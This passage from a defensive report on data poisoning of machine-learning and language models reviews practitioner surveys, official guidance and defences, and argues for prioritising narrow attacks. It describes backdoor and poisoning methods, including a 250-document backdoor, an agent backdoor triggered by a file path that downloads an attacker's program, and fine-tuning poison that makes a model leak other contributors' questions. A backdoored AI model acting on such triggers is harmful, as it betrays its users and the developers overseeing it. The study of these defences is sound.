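Even the narrow campaigns on record were detected mostly because they worked through search. When a chatbot links to Pravda articles, researchers can count the links. A model that had learned the same claim in training could repeat it without a link, and Columbia Journalism Review points out that sources vanish once text becomes part of a model's training data. A reader would see a confident answer and have no way to trace it to the people who planted the claim.

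## Surveys, official guidance and the order of defences

Nobody knows whether broad or narrow attacks are more common, so defenders have to set priorities with incomplete evidence. The argument that attackers will prefer narrow attacks implies that defenders should put those first. Surveys and official guidance show how far people in the field agree with that order, and tests of individual defences show what extra effort against each kind of attack could achieve.

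### What practitioners fear and what they have met

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020). They asked which single attack would affect each organization most. Ten chose poisoning, six model theft and four a backdoored model. The published counts for this question add up to 29, not 28, so at least one is slightly wrong. Of the 25 organizations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem.

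The sample included no startups, and most of the organizations worked in security-sensitive fields. There is also little evidence in the answers of whether they feared broad damage. A financial technology company said it was concerned about poisoning because of Tay and the risk of inappropriate recommendations, which is closer to behavioural poisoning than to a loss of accuracy.

In a larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), only two of 139 practitioners (1.4%) reported poisoning. Twenty-four (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but when asked for details, many gave vague answers or described data breaches and other ordinary security problems.

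One of the two wrote only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other reported that a partner company's employees, who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. That case resembles availability poisoning by insiders, who may benefit if the model fails. Another participant described an accident that looked like an attack. A badly configured filter had let in too many samples from one malware family, and the new model performed worse than the previous one.

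Participants who expected an attack in the next year were more worried about poisoning, but those who had already experienced one were not measurably more worried than the rest. About 17% thought such an attack was likely or very likely, and half thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Those who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their data.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their data and models. They concluded that poisoning is possible in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker can change an unrealistically large share of the training data. As an example, they describe a company where an attacker can reach 1% of the data, which is less than most published attacks need. Such a limit would hinder broad attacks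 more than narrow ones. The damage from FunPoison became clear only when 10% of the functions were poisoned, while the agent backdoor worked with 0.1% of the tokens.

In the same paper, Grosse and colleagues call defence against poisoning "well understood" and describe work on backdoors as an arms race in which researchers keep breaking each other's defences. They use "poisoning" to mean attacks that lower accuracy, so their assessment supports focusing new research on narrow attacks.

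*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) is a newer and much smaller study, with results for 12 participants, eight of whom had worked with neural networks. The sample is too small to show how common poisoning is. Participants with a background in cybersecurity were more likely to worry about attacks. The 2022 survey also found more concern among people who knew the subject, so how much concern a survey finds depends partly on who answers.

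Organizations that show little concern may still be at risk. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) notes that most organizations protect their models insufficiently and that observers usually blame a lack of knowledge.

### The objection that real attackers use simple methods

Practitioners may also have a good reason to ignore much of the research. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that security staff have not made elaborate defences a priority because actual attackers use simple tactics. The title refers to a common method in research papers, in which the attacker calculates how each small change to an input would affect the model's output, then makes the most useful changes.

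In a talk about the paper in February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that relied on this method. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing website detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages in one month. They examined some of these pages by hand and found decades-old tricks, such as blurring or cropping an image. But they admitted they could not prove their general claim.

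The phishing pages are examples of evasion, in which an attacker disguises an input to a finished model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detectors, whose internal workings outsiders usually can't see. Neither source is direct evidence about poisoning, but known poisoning attempts fit the pattern. For example, the spammers who targeted Gmail only had to mark their own messages as legitimate.

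The objection applies to elaborate attacks, whether broad or narrow. But a narrow attack can be simple, like the 250-document backdoor, which needed no access to the model and no complicated calculation. Defenders can therefore take the objection seriously and still defend against narrow attacks first, as long as they start with the simple ones.

Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that a defence can be worthwhile even if it only stops attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. But a company would need to know what attacks cost to judge whether a defence is worth its price. The team looked at 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's own work.

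### What the guidance recommends

In NIST's voluntary guidance, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call availability attacks "usually detectable" by standard metrics, but add that finding one only during testing or after release may be less desirable. By then the developer has already paid for the training. They therefore describe ways to prevent the damage, such as removing suspicious examples before training or training several models and combining their predictions by vote.

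They call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. As defences, they suggest controlling access to the data, keeping records of its origin and using differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can influence the model. Differential privacy can lower the model's accuracy, so a developer might accept a slightly less accurate model overall to prevent a targeted attack.

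For backdoors they list many more defences, including searching for triggers and inspecting the finished model. But most were designed for image classifiers with a fixed trigger, such as a white square in one corner. The list is long because researchers have written a lot about backdoors. The guidance does not rank backdoors above other attacks.

One method for protecting classifiers has a mathematical guarantee. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. Each added example falls in only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. If 70 of 100 models give the right answer and 30 give the same wrong one, an attacker needs at least 20 poisoned examples to force a tie. The guarantee would not cover an attack with 250 documents, which could reach every part. Each model would also have only a hundredth of the data to learn from, which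 would severely handicap a language model.

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum advising governments, Hershkovitz (2026) concludes that no single layer of defence can reliably prevent poisoning. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies published the memorandum in April, with support from the country's cyber directorate and defence ministry. Hershkovitz advises agencies to check the origin and integrity of data when they create a dataset or model, to rehearse how analysts would react to plausible but unreliable AI output, and to assume that some poisoning will succeed.

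He emphasises plausible errors and backdoors that stay dormant until a crisis, which suggests that he worries most about narrow attacks. But he makes the same recommendations for every kind of poisoning.

The two documents differ on how easy poisoning is. Vassilev and colleagues say real attacks are difficult because the attacker needs control over training, although they accept that someone with little money could alter part of a public dataset. Hershkovitz writes that poisoning often has a lower barrier to entry than a conventional cyberattack. Both can be right, because publishing bad data, as the Pravda network did, is easier than producing a chosen result in a finished model.

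### Testing overall and subgroup accuracy

Developers already run held-out tests to check whether their models work, so these tests provide some protection against broad damage with almost no extra work. They revealed the damage from FunPoison but not the agent backdoor.

Testing subgroups separately can catch damage that an average hides, often with few test cases. If a clean and a poisoned model classify the same people, and their correctness on each person has a correlation of 0.5, testing about 40 people gives an 80% chance of detecting the roughly 15-point drop in accuracy that Jagielski's group caused in one census subgroup.

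The developer usually doesn't know which group the attacker chose. Checking 100 groups while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% would take about 106 people per group, or 10,600 in all. A large company can do that, but it still has to guess the right groups. Subgroup tests can also reveal a bias towards a brand or country if the developer measures preferences as well as accuracy.

### Checking where data comes from and who can add it

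Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages separately. An attacker can buy an expired domain and replace the original page. To guard against this, the publisher can list a hash for each page, a short code calculated from its contents. If the page has changed, the hash will almost certainly no longer match, and the developer can leave the page out.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend that developers check downloaded pages against hashes calculated by the publisher. This basic check works equally well against broad and narrow attacks, because the developer doesn't have to recognise the poison. But it can't help if a page was already poisoned when the publisher calculated its hash. Records of where data came from also help a developer remove everything from a source that later proves harmful.

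Limits on contributors matter most for fine-tuning, where a few dozen examples can be enough for an attack. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies a contributor who wants to copy other people's training questions. The contributor submits examples that teach the model to produce a question when someone names a topic. After the model is released, the contributor names many topics and collects the questions it produces.

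With 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 honest ones, a model with 14 billion weights revealed 8.4% of the honest mathematics questions almost word for word, compared with 2.4% without poison. The attack barely changed the model's usefulness for ordinary tasks, so an accuracy test would probably miss it.

The attack was weaker in six of eight comparisons, across four models and two datasets, when contributors could only chat with the company's own model and could not write the answers themselves. In the earlier example, the model revealed 3.5% of the questions under this restriction. A company could also limit the number of examples per account, but an attacker could get around this by using several accounts. Adding honest data did not solve the problem, because the same number of poisoned examples worked about as well in larger datasets.

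### Filtering the data

Furukawa and Oprea tested whether filters could find the 100 poisoned examples. The best filter found 39% of them, and 63% of the examples it flagged were not poisoned. A language model that judged the quality of each example found only 4% of the poisoned examples. Of the examples it flagged, 1.7% were poisoned, slightly less than the 1.9% expected from flagging at random.

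Even the best filter would leave about 61 poisoned examples. With the same model and dataset, 50 were enough to raise the share of revealed questions to 8.8%. The attack would probably still work unless the filter happened to remove the most harmful examples.

Vassilev and colleagues report that filtering works better when poison makes up a relatively large part of the data. This helps against crude broad attacks, which need more poison, but existing filters could not reliably remove the text produced by either FunPoison or Poison Fountain. A method that works on one kind of data may also not work on another. Two methods that had found poisoned images failed against poisoned malware samples with correct labels.

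### Tracing bad behaviour to its source

Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, a technique that traces an attack on a released model back to the training examples responsible. It can help with any kind of poisoning that causes visible harm, but it can't find a backdoor that nobody has seen triggered, because tracing starts only after someone notices a fault.

Tracing can also come too late. OpenAI found the source of its models' habit of mentioning goblins only after its next model had started training. Poison spread over many ordinary pages would be harder to trace than that habit, which was easy to count. Hershkovitz calls methods for tracing attacks and repairing poisoned models immature and costly.

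### Searching for triggers

A developer can also look for a backdoor without waiting for an attack. For an image classifier, an algorithm can search for a small pattern that makes the model put almost any picture in the same class. If adding a few coloured dots makes the model label cats, cars and trees as "aeroplane", the dots may be a trigger.

The search is harder for language models. A model with 250,000 possible tokens has about 16 quadrillion possible three-token triggers, and the developer may not know what the backdoor makes the model do. A search algorithm doesn't have to try every combination, but it needs some sign that it is getting closer. Phrases similar to the real trigger sometimes provide that sign, as in some of Souly's experiments. A search for triggers can't find a general preference for one company, because that preference has no trigger.

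Another approach is to train a second program to recognise backdoored models, using thousands of example models, some clean and some poisoned. If the examples had to be as large as Olmo 3, a thousand of them would cost about $2.75 billion. Smaller examples would be cheaper, but a program trained on them might not work on a large model.

Even after finding a suspicious pattern, a developer may not be able to tell whether someone planted it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor looks the same as a natural pattern in the data. For example, if a model always follows the name of a medicine with the same warning, someone could have planted that link, or the model could have learned it from thousands of genuine leaflets.

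Developers can also search a language model for internal features linked to a backdoor, or try to block triggers when users enter them. NIST's guidance lists both as proposals, so developers can't yet rely on them to declare a model clean.

| Defence | What it can catch | What it can miss | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out monitoring | Large, broad losses | Rare triggers and small losses | FunPoison's damage was visible, but the agent backdoor was not |
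| Subgroup tests | Damage to groups the developer tests | Groups nobody thought of | Jagielski's group measured a 15-point loss in one subgroup |
| Records of data origin | Any poison added after the original record | Poison already in the source | A changed page fails the hash check |
| Limits on contributors | Any kind, by reducing the attacker's control | Attackers with many accounts | A restriction weakened the attack in six of eight comparisons by Furukawa and Oprea |
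| Filtering | Crude or plentiful poison | Poison that resembles good data | The best filter found 39% of poisoned fine-tuning examples |
| Tracing | The source of a fault someone has noticed | Backdoors that stay hidden | OpenAI traced an accidental habit to a reward signal |
| Trigger search | Some backdoors | Preferences without a trigger, and unexpected triggers | Similar phrases activated some of Souly's backdoors |

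### The case for putting narrow attacks first

If ordinary testing already catches most broad attacks, more of it will prevent little further damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer faces ten broad and ten narrow attacks a year. An undetected broad attack does 100 units of damage, and an undetected narrow attack does 40. The developer's tests catch 95% of the broad attacks and 10% of the narrow ones. The expected annual damage is then 50 units from broad attacks and 360 from narrow ones.

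| Change in the developer's tests | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|
| Catch 30% of narrow attacks instead of 10% | −80 |
| Catch 97% of broad attacks instead of 95% | −20 |
| Stop regular testing and catch only 30% of broad attacks | +650 |

If both improvements take the same effort, the developer should work on defences against narrow attacks. A research team could use the same reasoning, since defences against hidden poisoning are less developed. Records of the data's origin and limits on contributors protect against both kinds of attack, so the developer doesn't have to choose between the two when using these measures.

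The table also shows that abandoning regular testing would cost eight times as much as the improvement against narrow attacks would save, so developers can't take the existing protection for granted. They could lose it gradually, for example if they stop updating their tests and the answers leak into the training data. Testing also can't stop a saboteur who only wants to waste the developer's money.

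Smaller developers may start with much less protection. If a team's tests caught only half of the broad attacks, raising that share to 90% would reduce the expected loss by 400 units. Such a team should improve its ordinary tests first, unless narrow attacks are far more frequent or harmful than in this example.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model and tests it with 200 questions, of which the model answers 80% correctly. If its results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the model it is compared against, the hospital can reliably detect only an accuracy drop of about 7 percentage points or more. A smaller drop could still affect many patients.

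Regular updates make gradual damage easier to miss. If each weekly update lowers accuracy by half a point, the hospital will see nothing unusual when it compares the model with the previous week's version. Comparing every update with the original model would reliably reveal the decline after about 14 weeks, when the total loss reached 7 points. A test with 10,000 questions would reveal it after about two weeks.

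Attackers have already exploited regular updates. Besides Tay and Gmail's filter, Vassilev and colleagues mention VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Attackers submitted many similar samples of one family of ransomware so that the service would misclassify it. They wanted a narrow change, but someone who wanted to make the service useless could use the same method.

### How the order changes with the defender

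**A frontier developer** trains the largest models and usually has extensive tests, saved checkpoints and staff who watch each run. It should first keep these protections working. Its next priorities should be records of where data came from and limits on who can contribute to fine-tuning. After that, it should run subgroup tests and search for harmful behaviour in situations where an attacker would have much to gain, such as when an agent is typing commands, because ordinary benchmarks are least likely to cover these situations.

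This order of defences assumes that the developer's tests are as good as its budget suggests. The failures at Anthropic and OpenAI are a reason to check this, which the developer can do by deliberately poisoning a small model and seeing whether its staff notice.

A company fine-tuning a model should begin with a good test of the task it cares about and use it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. This takes little effort. The company should also know who supplied each example, because a few contributors can make up a large share of a small dataset. If it updates the model regularly, it should keep the original test and model for later comparisons.

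It should wait until then to spend much on searching for backdoors. A company that accepts examples from the public is an exception, because Furukawa and Oprea's attack needed few examples and barely affected ordinary performance. It should restrict contributions before it starts collecting them, because filtering them later may not work.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can't inspect or filter the training data unless the developer has published it. Broad damage is a smaller worry, because the user can try the model on real tasks and choose another if it does badly. A narrow attack may go unnoticed in such a trial, and may persist even after further training. The user should therefore start by checking who published the model and whether the downloaded file matches the publisher's hash. These checks protect against a tampered copy, but not against a dishonest publisher or poison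 in the original training data.

The user should then test the model on the names, file paths and documents it will process at work. These tests might have exposed the agent backdoor triggered by a company's own file path. Scanning downloaded files for malicious software is also worthwhile, but it won't find behaviour stored in the weights.

Vassilev and colleagues advise treating a model as an untrusted part of any system that uses it. For an agent, this could mean blocking downloads from unapproved addresses and requiring a person to confirm risky commands. Such a block could have stopped the backdoored agent from downloading the attacker's program, even if nobody found the backdoor.
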